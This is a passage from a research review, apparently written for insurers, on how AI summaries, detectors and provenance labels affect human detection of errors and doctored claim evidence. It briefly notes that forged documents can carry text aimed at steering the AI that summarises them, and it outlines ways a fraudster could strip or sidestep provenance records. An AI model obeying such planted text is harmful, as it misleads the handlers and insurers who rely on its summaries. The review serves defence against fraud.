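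One peer reviewer objected that a shift of emphasis may be reasonable editorial judgement, and that the study did not compare the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts where such judgement should not apply, because every part of an interview is equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, did not accept this, arguing that there would be no point in summarising if every part were equally valid. The area chair seems right about interviews, and the objection also applies to claims files, where a surveyor's report should get more space than a parking receipt. An insurer therefore can't measure omissions until someone decides which facts the summary should contain. The missing human comparison is also a gap, since colleagues' handwritten file notes presumably soften and omit things too.

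The researchers tried 18 ways of reducing the distortions. One method summarised the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, gave each a fixed share of the length, and joined the results. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the university's own account, reports that some methods helped particular models in particular situations, but none worked in every case and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

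### What a change of tone does to a decision

The San Diego team also tested whether a changed tone affects people's decisions. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, and said whether they would buy the product. Those who read the originals said they would buy in 52% of cases, and those who read the summaries in 84%. Readers of the summaries would also have paid 4.5% more for the same product.

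Press coverage, the university's account and the published paper's abstract all describe people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives more exact shares, 52.3% and 83.7%, which amount to a relative increase of 60%.

In their reply to the reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that they used only summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The four original models did this to only about 4% of the Amazon reviews, so it is a more serious misunderstanding to take the result as the effect of AI summaries in general, as Live Science's headline does. Shifts in the other direction, mostly from positive to neutral, were more common, and nobody tested how they affected sales. If the other 96% of summaries had no effect on buying, the average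 effect over all summaries would be a little over one percentage point.

In the cases the experiment covers, a favourable rewording changed many people's decisions. These people had no warning that anything had changed and no way to find out, because each person saw either the review or the summary. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reviewer reads only the summary. It does not measure over-reliance, because it cannot show how often a reviewer with access to the file would notice the difference.

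A claims handler should be harder to sway than a shopper choosing a headlamp, because the handler has more at stake and has training, a policy document and a supervisor. But a handler who has never seen the roof depends on the file for almost everything, while a shopper can form an opinion of a headlamp without the review.

(The same study's much-quoted hallucination rate of 60% concerns a separate task, in which models had to judge news stories from after their training without any source to read. It is not an error rate for summaries.)

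### One false sentence among true ones

People who had the source text in front of them have missed many false statements in summaries, even though these should be easier to catch than omissions. The evidence comes from datasets that researchers use to test summarising systems, in which annotators read a document and its summary and record whether the summary is faithful. One unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful.

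Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether annotators had applied that rule. Four widely used datasets recorded only one verdict per summary, so the researchers had five language models judge every sentence separately, then combined each model's judgements using either the strict rule or an average. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under averaging. On two of the datasets, the annotators' verdicts correlated more closely with the average than with the strict score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

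The models' judgements were imperfect. When a person labelled 492 of the sentences without seeing the models' answers, those answers differed from the person's labels on between 10% and 29% of sentences, depending on the model and the dataset. Such mistakes hurt the strict score more than the average, because one false alarm makes a good summary fail. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much error their comparison could tolerate, and all five models were within that limit.

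The manual check is more persuasive than the correlations. The researchers called a summary suspicious if annotators had judged it faithful but all five models had flagged at least one sentence. For up to 25 suspicious summaries from each dataset, a person then compared the source with the sentences that all five models had flagged.

| Dataset | Average sentences per summary | "Faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
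|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Overall, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful, and the rest were faithful or too unclear to judge. The confirmed errors included swapped names, overstatements, invented details and statements attributed to the wrong source, all of which would matter in a claim. Others, especially in HaluEval, were stray website text in a news summary, which a claims handler would probably spot and ignore.

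The range from 2% to 40% is too wide to support a general figure for how often people pass a faulty summary. The share does not track summary length, since the dataset with the longest summaries had the second-lowest share. Differences in how the original researchers recruited and instructed their annotators may explain much of the variation.

The term "averaging bias" also goes further than the evidence, because it implies that annotators weighed up the sentences and forgave the odd false one, when they may have missed it. A reader who overlooks some errors at random is more likely to pass a summary with one false sentence than one with three, so their verdicts would also track the average. In AggreFact-Other, the typical summary had two sentences, so one false sentence is about half the text. It is hard to believe that many annotators noticed it and decided that half was good enough.

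An insurer would want to know whether handlers miss a wrong date or notice it and let it go because the rest of the page is sound. A clear instruction to reject any summary with a material error might be enough if they notice the error, but it will do little if they don't. Either way, a handler's approval of a whole page is weak evidence that anyone has checked each sentence.

### Doctors checking drafts

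In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested primary care physicians, who, unlike annotators, ordinarily have patients depending on them. Twenty physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

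epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 35% to 45% of physicians, or seven to nine of the twenty, sent each faulty AI draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with each error, between four and eight must have edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that a physician reviewed the draft carefully.

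The experiment also offers some evidence on whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The planted errors included both factual inaccuracies and potentially harmful omissions. The number of physicians who missed each error varied only from 13 to 15, which suggests that omissions were not much harder to notice. Four errors and twenty readers are too few to settle the question. Gaps are also easier to notice in a reply to a patient than in a summary of a long file, because the reply is short and a doctor already knows roughly what a safe answer should contain. The handler with the October quote has no such knowledge. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people reliably catch false statements and miss only omissions.

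Like Beck's experiment, this one had no group working without AI output, so its two-thirds miss rate does not measure automation bias. That rate is close to the crowdworkers' miss rate on values that broke a counting rule, and far above their miss rate on digit errors.

Live trials suggest that fewer bad drafts would reach real patients than the simulation implies, because clinicians ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three trials in working clinics, staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts, although the 17.5% later rose to 36%. In that trial, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. But in another study in the review, cancer specialists assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient messages and judged that about 7% of them posed a risk of severe harm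 or death.

A doctor who distrusts a draft can write three sentences to replace it. Claims handlers probably cannot discard summaries as freely as these clinicians discarded drafts, because they would then have to read the file.

### Error rates on long files

These experiments do not measure how often a current model gets a long file wrong, which an insurer deciding whether to buy a summarising tool would like to know. The longest text in the San Diego study was 3,169 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about five pages of English. In answering a reviewer, Alessa and colleagues noted earlier research in which models favoured the opening more strongly as texts grew longer. If that still holds, their figures understate the problem for a sixty-page file, though newer models may handle long texts better.

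Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared a set of real replies with drafts from AI systems including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing by a physician, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Leaving out relevant context is therefore not limited to small or obsolete models. However, the study tested replies to patients rather than summaries, so it cannot show how often AI summaries of claims files omit context.

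When a supplier does quote an error rate, it matters whether the rate is per sentence or per summary. If 1% of sentences are false and the errors fall independently, a supplier can advertise 99% accuracy even though 18% of 20-sentence summaries contain at least one false statement. If 2% of sentences are false, 33% of those summaries do. The handler decides on the whole file, so the handler needs the rate per summary.

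Neither rate includes omissions. To count those, someone who has read the file must list the facts that could change the decision, then check the summary for each one. In the storm claim, that list might have eight facts, and a summary that left out only the October quote would score 100% for the truth of its sentences and 87.5% for coverage. Yet the October quote could be the reason to refuse the claim. The UK Home Office found 9% of the summaries from its asylum interview tool to be faulty, but what any such figure means depends on whether the evaluators looked for missing facts as well as false ones.

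## Can reviewers detect a doctored file, and what does an AI summary do to their chances?

An AI summary can accurately repeat the figures in a forged invoice, and the reviewer then reads them in tidy prose instead of on the invoice. To judge how much harm this does, we need to know how well reviewers spot forgeries when they have the documents themselves.

Most people are bad at detecting doctored files. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They did best on audio (62.1%), followed by video (57.3%), images (53.2%) and text (52.0%). Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, covered only still pictures of faces. They found almost the same average, 56.1%, but concluded that people do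 beat chance. The two teams differ mainly over the margin of error, which for Diel's estimate runs from 48.9% to 62.1% and so includes 50%. The disagreement matters little to a claims office, because a reviewer who is right 56% of the time is a poor safeguard either way.

Results vary widely between sets of pictures, though. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which 50,444 people correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.35, compared with about 0.28 for someone who scores 55.5% with no bias towards either answer. The same article cites a study of 3,002 people who scored slightly below 50% on images. People can therefore detect some synthetic photographs, but high scores may not last. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic photographs as legal evidence, warns that cues that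 used to reveal fakes, such as distorted text, are becoming unreliable.

Many of these experiments used pictures generated entirely by a model, but an insurance fraudster may prefer to alter a genuine photograph. IT-Online describes a demonstration by SAS, a company that sells detection software, in which a photograph of a real car was altered to show a damaged windscreen and new number plates.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports a test of such edits in which 153 participants each judged 20 photographs, with no time limit. They recognised 63.8% of the edited photographs and wrongly called 28.4% of the real ones edited. AI editing can leave faint traces across the whole picture, even outside the altered patch. When the researchers restored the original pixels there, participants recognised only 56.2% of the edits, and their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.92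 to 0.73.

Reviewers may look straight at an altered part of an image and still miss the edit, another case of "looking but not seeing". *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) recorded the gaze of 59 people as they judged whether images contained AI edits, and concluded that looking at an edit does not mean detecting it.

### Documents, and the people who read them for a living

In *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowdworkers rated the realism of 935 AI-made receipts and 300 real ones. If a rating of 3 or less out of 5 counts as a vote for "fake", the workers flagged 77% of the AI-made receipts and 12% of the real ones. The best of five AI models flagged 97.2% and 7.0%. Its main advantage was checking arithmetic, since the items on many of the fake receipts did not add up to the subtotal. The comparison favours the models because the researchers told them to check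 the sums but asked the workers to judge only appearance, though a busy handler probably doesn't add up receipts either.

Edited documents seem harder to detect. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports on a study that used GPT-Image-2, a newer image model, to change totals, dates and transaction numbers in receipts and business forms. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time.

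Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* reports that people were only 50% accurate on photographs of damaged vehicles, and that experienced professionals did no better than chance. Milliman advises insurers on this problem, so an independent replication would be useful.

The study that most closely matches a reviewer checking a doctored file comes from lending. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people with experience of underwriting or loan processing. Each received one applicant's package of bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar papers. AI agents had forged every file by replacing the owner's name, address and identifying numbers in genuine PDFs, leaving the amounts and dates unchanged. The reviewers had to record any doubts about authenticity, but nobody told them that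 the package contained forgeries.

Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) named something the agents had changed. All 14 were based on mismatched numbers, such as two versions of an account number in one statement. Nobody identified an edit from its appearance. Some reviewers complained that transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shading and layout.

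Reviewers caught 9 of 23 forgeries (39%) in which the numbers within a single file were inconsistent. They caught 5 of 78 (6%) in which the inconsistency was visible only by comparing one file with another, and none of the 31 in which the numbers were consistent throughout.

The experiment had only three reviewers, working for fees of $25 or $30, so it cannot establish a catch rate for a profession. It also cannot measure false alarms, because the packages contained no genuine files. Ren's employer, Scam.AI, sells fraud detection. I would still put some weight on the pattern, because Ren and colleagues checked every stated reason against the original document and found that appearance never led a reviewer to the forgery.

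Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites research in which people overestimated their ability to detect fake video and relied on visual cues that did not help. With images, by contrast, *Is this real?* found that people had little confidence in their judgements and tended to call fakes real. In a survey of 300 claims professionals for Verisk's *The Democratization of Fraud* (2026), 57% did not feel very confident of detecting manipulation at scale.

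In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that participants beat chance on both faces and voices, but skill at one did not carry over to the other. Insurers therefore have reason to doubt that they can send everything suspicious to the same few skilled reviewers, since a handler who is good with photographs may be no help with a recorded telephone call.

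### A doctored roof claim

Suppose a homeowner claims £6,800 from her insurer, saying that a storm on 8 March tore tiles off the back of her house. The roof is undamaged, but she has used an AI editor to add a hole to a photograph of it. *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors* (Baluch, 2026) quotes an SAS adviser who calls this kind of editing "as easy as point-and-click or drag-and-drop". She has also typed a fake invoice from a roofer and a fake statement from a neighbour.

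According to the AI summary, a photograph shows missing tiles on the rear slope, a roofer charged £6,800 to replace them, a neighbour saw tiles fall during the storm, and the evidence is consistent. The handler could compare each sentence of the summary with its source and find no mistake.

In the photograph, a row of tiles beside the hole is repeated, and the tree behind the house is in full leaf, which is odd for early March. The description "missing tiles on the rear slope" leaves out both clues. The image file's metadata shows that it was last saved by an editing program. The invoice and the neighbour's statement are PDFs with the same author name, created eleven minutes apart. A system that extracts only the visible text discards all of this before the language model starts writing.

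The invoice is dated 6 March, two days before the storm. The one-page summary gives the amount but not the date, which is an ordinary omission at that length. The invoice and the statement misspell "guttering" in the same way, but the model spells it correctly in the summary.

The word "consistent" is also misleading, because the handler will probably take it to mean that independent people agree, and the summary has hidden the evidence she would need to check whether they do. Suppose she starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is honest, and that a supporting document of this kind turns up five times as often in honest claims as in false ones. Two documents from unconnected people raise the odds to 100 to 1 (4 × 5 × 5), leaving a 1% chance that the claim is false. If one person wrote both, the second adds nothing, so the odds are only 20 to 1 and the chance of a false claim is nearly 5%.

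Text inside a submitted document can also steer the AI summary. Koltsov and Vatolin (2026) write in *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* that document forgeries increasingly target the AI systems that read them.

The summarising model probably won't point out the edits unprompted. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3% on a score for marking the altered parts of documents, where 100% is a perfect match. The paper's own specialised system averaged 36.5%, which is still low. More recent general models may do better than GPT-5.4.

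### What the summary probably does to the catch rate

Searches turned up no experiment that gave reviewers AI summaries of doctored files. The loan reviewers were given the files themselves, and the summary experiments described earlier used genuine sources. Any claim about how AI summaries affect the detection of doctored files, including those below, is therefore an inference.

Let d be the share of doctored files that reviewers catch when they open the documents, s the share they catch from the summary alone, and o the share of files in which they open the documents. With summaries, they catch

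o × d + (1 − o) × s

A reviewer who always opens the documents catches a share d of forgeries. The summary therefore raises the catch rate only if s, the share reviewers catch from the summary, is greater than d.

This is hard to believe for the roof photograph. People recognised about 64% of edited photographs in the test with 153 participants, but a handler who reads only a line of text about missing tiles can't see signs of editing. If she catches no edited photographs from the summary alone and opens the photograph in a quarter of claims, her catch rate drops from 64% to 16%.

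For numbers and dates that disagree across documents, d may be very low; it was 6% among the loan reviewers. Software that compared every date and account number in the file and printed the ones that clash could easily do better. The same tool might therefore make reviewers worse at catching doctored photographs but better at catching a careless forger's paperwork. It would have to print both conflicting dates, however, because a summary that hides contradictions makes them harder to catch.

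The formula probably makes summaries look better than they are. It assumes that a handler who has just read "the evidence is consistent" examines the photograph as closely as one who has not. Research on automation bias suggests that reading the summary would make her look less closely.

### When software gives a verdict

An insurer can also run a detector on the photographs and documents and show the handler its verdict. People do score higher with some kind of help. Diel and colleagues found an average of 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve detection, but that figure covers training and exaggerated fakes as well as AI support. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research in which combining human and model predictions improved performance, while misleading model output pushed people towards wrong decisions.

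*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) reports an experiment at Osaka University on how much weight people give to such a verdict. In the main study, 87 students each read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some of the articles, GPT-2 (an early language model) had written others, and the rest had a human-written opening that GPT-2 had continued. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw a second estimate from either ChatGPT (45 students) or a fellow student (42 students), and could then revise their own.

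The researchers measured reliance as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

On average, students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and fellow students' advice a weight of 0.326. A weight of 0.6 means that a student who started at 40 and saw advice of 80 settled on 64. But the two sources were almost equally accurate. ChatGPT averaged 0.721 and fellow students 0.719, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "50" scores 0.603.

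I don't think this shows blind faith in a machine. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to give each about half the weight. By that standard, the students gave slightly too much weight to ChatGPT's advice and much too little to each other's. Those with ChatGPT's advice also improved more, from 0.703 to 0.734, while those with advice from peers went from 0.713 to 0.727. But when the advice was poor, ChatGPT's was less likely than a peer's to improve the student's answer.

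Nor did the students always rank the machine first. In sessions held in 2025, they gave linguists a weight of 0.551 and ChatGPT 0.505.

The task also differed from fraud review. Students estimated how much of a text was machine-written, not whether a claim was false, and they could move their estimate part of the way towards the advice, whereas a claims handler must either investigate a flagged claim or pay it.

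### Ten thousand claims

Whether a handler should believe a flag depends on how rare doctored claims are. Suppose that 100 of an insurer's 10,000 claims contain manipulated material (an illustrative figure), and that its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. The detector raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right. Ten of the 9,415 unflagged claims are also doctored.

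The table applies the same calculation to the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on receipts.

| Detector | Doctored claims flagged, of 100 | Honest claims flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right | Doctored claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 693 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81 | 228 | 26% | 19 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53 | 564 | 9% | 47 |
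| Grok 4 | 100 | 8,940 | 1% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11 | 168 | 6% | 89 |
| Crowdworkers | 77 | 1,188 | 6% | 23 |

In every row, most flags are wrong, even for the model with the best overall score. The receipts were also an easy test, because a model had made each one from scratch and often got the sums wrong. *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025) reports that a commercial detector caught only 55 of 100 partly edited pictures.

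A handler who works through the invented detector's flags has a 19% chance of finding that her first ten are all false alarms. If missing a doctored claim creates 300 minutes of extra work for her, as a wrong summary did in the earlier example, investigating a flag spares her an average of 46 minutes of that later work. But telephoning the roofer and obtaining the original image file could easily take an hour, so she would save time by ignoring the flag. This arithmetic suggests that handlers would ignore flags, but their behaviour was not measured.

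A quick look at the photograph cannot replace the telephone call. If the reviewer judges flagged photographs as well as the 153 participants did, and independently of the detector, she confirms 57 of the 90 correct flags and 141 of the 495 false ones. She therefore clears 33 cheats whom the detector had caught, and most of the people she accuses are honest.

The handler has less reason to check a claim that the detector hasn't flagged. The chance that the claim is doctored falls from 1% before the detector runs to about 0.1% afterwards, so the average time saved by checking it falls from 3 minutes to about 20 seconds. Trusting any one of these claims is sensible, but if she trusts them all, nobody examines the ten doctored claims that the detector missed. The breast-screening readers described earlier missed more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked than they did when working without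 it, and handlers may react similarly to unflagged photographs.

She also wouldn't notice if the detector were worse, because she would still see "image check passed" in the summary of the roof claim. If the detector caught only 55% of the doctored claims, with the same false-alarm rate, 45 would pass instead of ten.

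## Do accurate labels and provenance records help people detect manipulated content?

In the roof claim, "image check passed" comes from after-the-fact detection, in which software analyzes the finished photograph. A label can also use information recorded when someone made or edited the file, so it doesn't depend on a detector's estimate.

The simplest source is *self-disclosure*, where the person who submits a file says how they made it, perhaps by ticking a box marked "edited with AI". The homeowner who added a hole to her roof would leave the box empty. A *signed provenance record* depends less on her honesty because the camera or editing program writes it. A *watermark* is a faint pattern that a program hides in the pixels or sound for matching software to detect later. It can remain after a record attached to the file is lost, but it doesn't help if the program she used doesn't add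 one.

### How a signed record works

A widely discussed standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) divides each record into assertions, which are statements about the file, a "claim" that ties the statements to a signer, and a digital signature. (This kind of claim has nothing to do with insurance.)

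Suppose the homeowner first photographs her undamaged roof with a phone that supports the standard. The standard requires the phone to record a list of actions, starting with "created", and a link to the file's contents. The link is a hash, a short code calculated from those contents. The phone can also add the time, place and device. It then signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.

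When the photograph arrives, the insurer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If even one pixel has changed since the phone signed it, the hashes no longer match. The software also checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, because anyone can issue their own certificate.

Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the tool that creates a provenance record signs it on behalf of whoever holds the signing credential. The holder is often not the photographer and may be the company that makes the phone. The core standard leaves out personal identity, partly for privacy. A named person can add their own signature, which a companion specification, *Identity Assertion*, treats as independent evidence.

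The homeowner then opens the photograph in an AI editor that also supports the standard, and adds the hole. The editor checks the phone's record and notes the result, lists the original photograph as the "parent" of the new one, records that AI made the edit, and signs a new record with a new hash. A handler who opened this record would learn in one line that AI had altered the picture. But she would have to rely on the editor's check of the original, because the new file doesn't usually contain the original's data.

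A record can also include a time stamp from an independent service, which proves that the file existed by a certain moment but not how old the damage it shows was by then. If a photograph of the hole had a time stamp of 2 March, it would disprove a claim that a storm on 8 March caused the damage. But a time stamp of 9 March wouldn't show whether the hole was one day old or three years old.

### Lost records and true records of false claims

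The homeowner can remove the incriminating line by taking a screenshot, which makes a new picture with no history. Honest claimants can lose their records too, if they send photographs through a messaging app or upload page that doesn't support the standard and discards the record when it compresses the file. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that people can remove records. It suggests keeping a copy of the record in online storage, where software can find it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a compact description of the picture). This works only if someone stored a copy and the insurer looks for it.

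Provenance records can also fail for innocent reasons. If a claimant crops her neighbour's car out of a photo, the file's hash changes, just as it would if a fraudster added fake damage, so an old record still attached to the file will no longer match. A record without a time stamp becomes invalid when its signing certificate expires, so a genuine photo of a stolen watch, taken years before the burglary, might fail the check.

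Even a perfect record shows only where a file came from and what edits the tools recorded, and C2PA stresses that it cannot show that a claim is true. The homeowner could photograph her neighbour's damaged roof, or her own roof after a different storm. She could also display the forged picture on a good screen and photograph the screen. In each case, the phone would correctly record that it had taken an unedited photograph.

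### How people read provenance records

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how ordinary people use provenance information. In the study, 595 people in the US and UK viewed nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed. On five-point scales, they rated how much they trusted each image or video and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a panel listing the media's signers and edits.

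The records helped people judge pictures that had been deceptively assembled from several others. For one of these, average agreement with the false claim fell from 3.09 to 2.17, where 1 means "definitely disagree". For the other, which was about the participant's own country, it fell from 2.60 to 1.78. These drops may be partly due to participants reconsidering their first answers, because no group rated the feed twice without the records.

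I think the more serious limitation is that the records were unusually complete. Feng and colleagues wrote them from investigations by Snopes, a fact-checking site, and the panel displayed the original pictures beside the fake. The fall in agreement therefore shows what people can do when they have a full edit history, which a dishonest claimant has strong reason to withhold.

The records also helped with only some kinds of deception. One item was a genuine photograph of a meteor passing over a volcano, reposted with the false claim that the meteor had flown into the volcano, which no edit history could expose. For unedited lifestyle items, participants' agreement rose by an average of 0.21 points after they saw the records, but their answers got no closer to the truth overall. The most likely explanation is that a clean record made people more willing to believe both true and false captions.

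About half the participants saw a feed in which some records were marked "incomplete" or "invalid". "Incomplete" meant that someone had edited the item in a tool that didn't update the record, and "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the record. The table shows how much participants' agreement with the claim changed, on average, once they could see the records.

| Record | Claim was true | Claim was false |
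|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with no marks | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a feed where others had marks | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

In the first two rows, people's beliefs became more accurate or didn't change. In the last two, people became more sceptical of everything, and an invalid record reduced belief in true claims more than in false ones. The rows contain different items, which may explain some of the contrast.

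It is fairer to compare people who saw the same item with and without the mark, because they were randomly assigned to feeds. An "incomplete" mark lowered agreement with a true claim about one news picture by 0.43 points, and an "invalid" mark lowered it by 1.16 points for another. An "incomplete" mark on one of the deceptive composites made no significant difference.

Feng and colleagues argue that participants confused the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the image. One participant liked the icon's colour change because it "indicated there could be a problem with the image", when the problem was in the record. Others took the name Adobe in the panel as a sign of manipulation. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the panels at 4.11 out of 5.

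Believing content somewhat less after seeing an "invalid" mark is reasonable if the mark means tampering, but much less reasonable if the cause is an expired certificate. The researchers deliberately left the marks unexplained to imitate a public launch. An insurer could explain them to its staff in ten minutes, but it is unknown whether that would be enough.

### Shorter labels

A short label under a picture is easier to take in than a panel listing the picture's edits. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a label, then did an unrelated task before rating how much they believed what the post implied.

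Every kind of label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If belief is normally distributed, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations moves a typical reader from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 42nd. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined "generated using artificial intelligence" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.34.

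An "AI-generated" label describes how a post was made, not whether what it implies is true. People evidently took it as information about truth as well, because it made them believe the post less, and participants said it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. The label had no significant effect on whether they said they would share the post, like it or look for more information. The last result is discouraging for insurers, because a label on a suspicious photograph ought to prompt the claims handler to look further.

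All the images in both experiments were AI-made and misleading, so believing them less was always the right response. The experiments can therefore show that labels made people more suspicious, but not whether labels improved their sensitivity (d′), which is their ability to tell misleading images from accurate ones. A handler who became equally suspicious of every labelled photograph would score well in this design, but would also doubt a claimant who had used AI to blur a child's face.

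Longer labels don't seem to help much. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, each saw six AI-made images. The shortest label was "AI-generated". A longer one added a description and the name of the model, and the longest also warned that the image might not represent real events. On a five-point scale, participants rated the longest label 0.70 points clearer and 1.15 points more informative than the shortest. But label length had no significant effect on how believable or manipulated the images seemed.

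The subject of the image mattered more. People rated pictures of protests, police and robot troops 0.45 points less believable than pictures of mountains, animals and people's faces. Chen and colleagues attribute this to higher stakes, but robot troops are also less plausible than mountains, and there were only three pictures of each type. The experiment had no unlabelled AI images, so it can't show whether even the shortest label affected how believable people found a picture.

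### When the label is on the summary

The labels discussed so far describe an item of evidence. A label such as "AI wrote this summary" describes the handler's summary of that evidence. In the roof claim, that label could be accurate whether the photographs in the file were forged or genuine.

If the same system writes every summary, the label appears on every file, so it can't help a handler pick out the faulty summaries. It could still be useful if it made her check all of them more carefully. Two studies of research abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers, give some idea of whether it would.

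In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with some knowledge of machine learning read original abstracts, abstracts that a small language model had written from the full paper, and abstracts that the model had edited. Readers who had to guess the type without a label did little better than chance. They were right 35 times out of 98, when chance would give about 33, and they recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts that the model had written by itself.

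The other readers knew which type they had. The table gives the average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosure raises trust, because ratings were significantly above zero only among readers who knew who wrote the abstracts. But this compares each group with zero rather than with the other group. For wholly AI-written abstracts, the closest match to a claims summary, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.03. Readers' beliefs about authorship made no significant difference to trust either, although only ten guesses were "AI-written", too few to conclude much from.

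In their comments, readers who had to guess looked for signs of a machine, such as odd phrases or an unusually smooth style. Those who knew wrote more about missing numbers and weak evidence. A label might therefore keep a handler from being distracted by a summary's style. But the abstracts contained no planted mistakes, so the study can't show whether the readers who knew would have caught more of them.

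In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how people edited a text rather than what they thought of it. They asked 297 people with a computer science background to edit three abstracts each, with extracts from the paper alongside. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some abstracts were the originals, and GPT-4o had written the others.

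Editors changed an average of 245 characters in AI-written abstracts when they had no information about the source, and about 210 when they knew it was AI. The difference was not significant, and there was no sign that the label prompted more editing. For human-written abstracts, the average fell from 310 to 248 when editors knew a person had written them. That fall was just significant (p = 0.045), but the calculation treated each editor's three abstracts as unrelated, so the result may not be reliable.

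Among editors who said they would use AI for such writing themselves, those who knew that an abstract was AI-written changed less of it, perhaps because the label reassured them. However, reviewers accepted 77.3% of the edited AI abstracts when the editors had known the source and 70.6% when they hadn't. If that difference is real (p = 0.081), the informed editors may have made fewer but better changes.

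The number of characters changed is a crude measure of how carefully someone checked a text. A reviewer can edit a text and still leave the error in, as happened in some of the physicians' replies to patients, and a handler could check every figure in a summary, find them all correct and change nothing.

### What is different in a claims office

Participants in these experiments only gave ratings or edited a text, whereas a claims handler may have to explain her decision to the claimant or an ombudsman. A 0.5-point drop in her trust in a photograph isn't a reasonable ground for refusing a claim. She also sees labels all day. Wittenberg and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, both warn that labels may lose their effect with repetition, which their short experiments couldn't measure.

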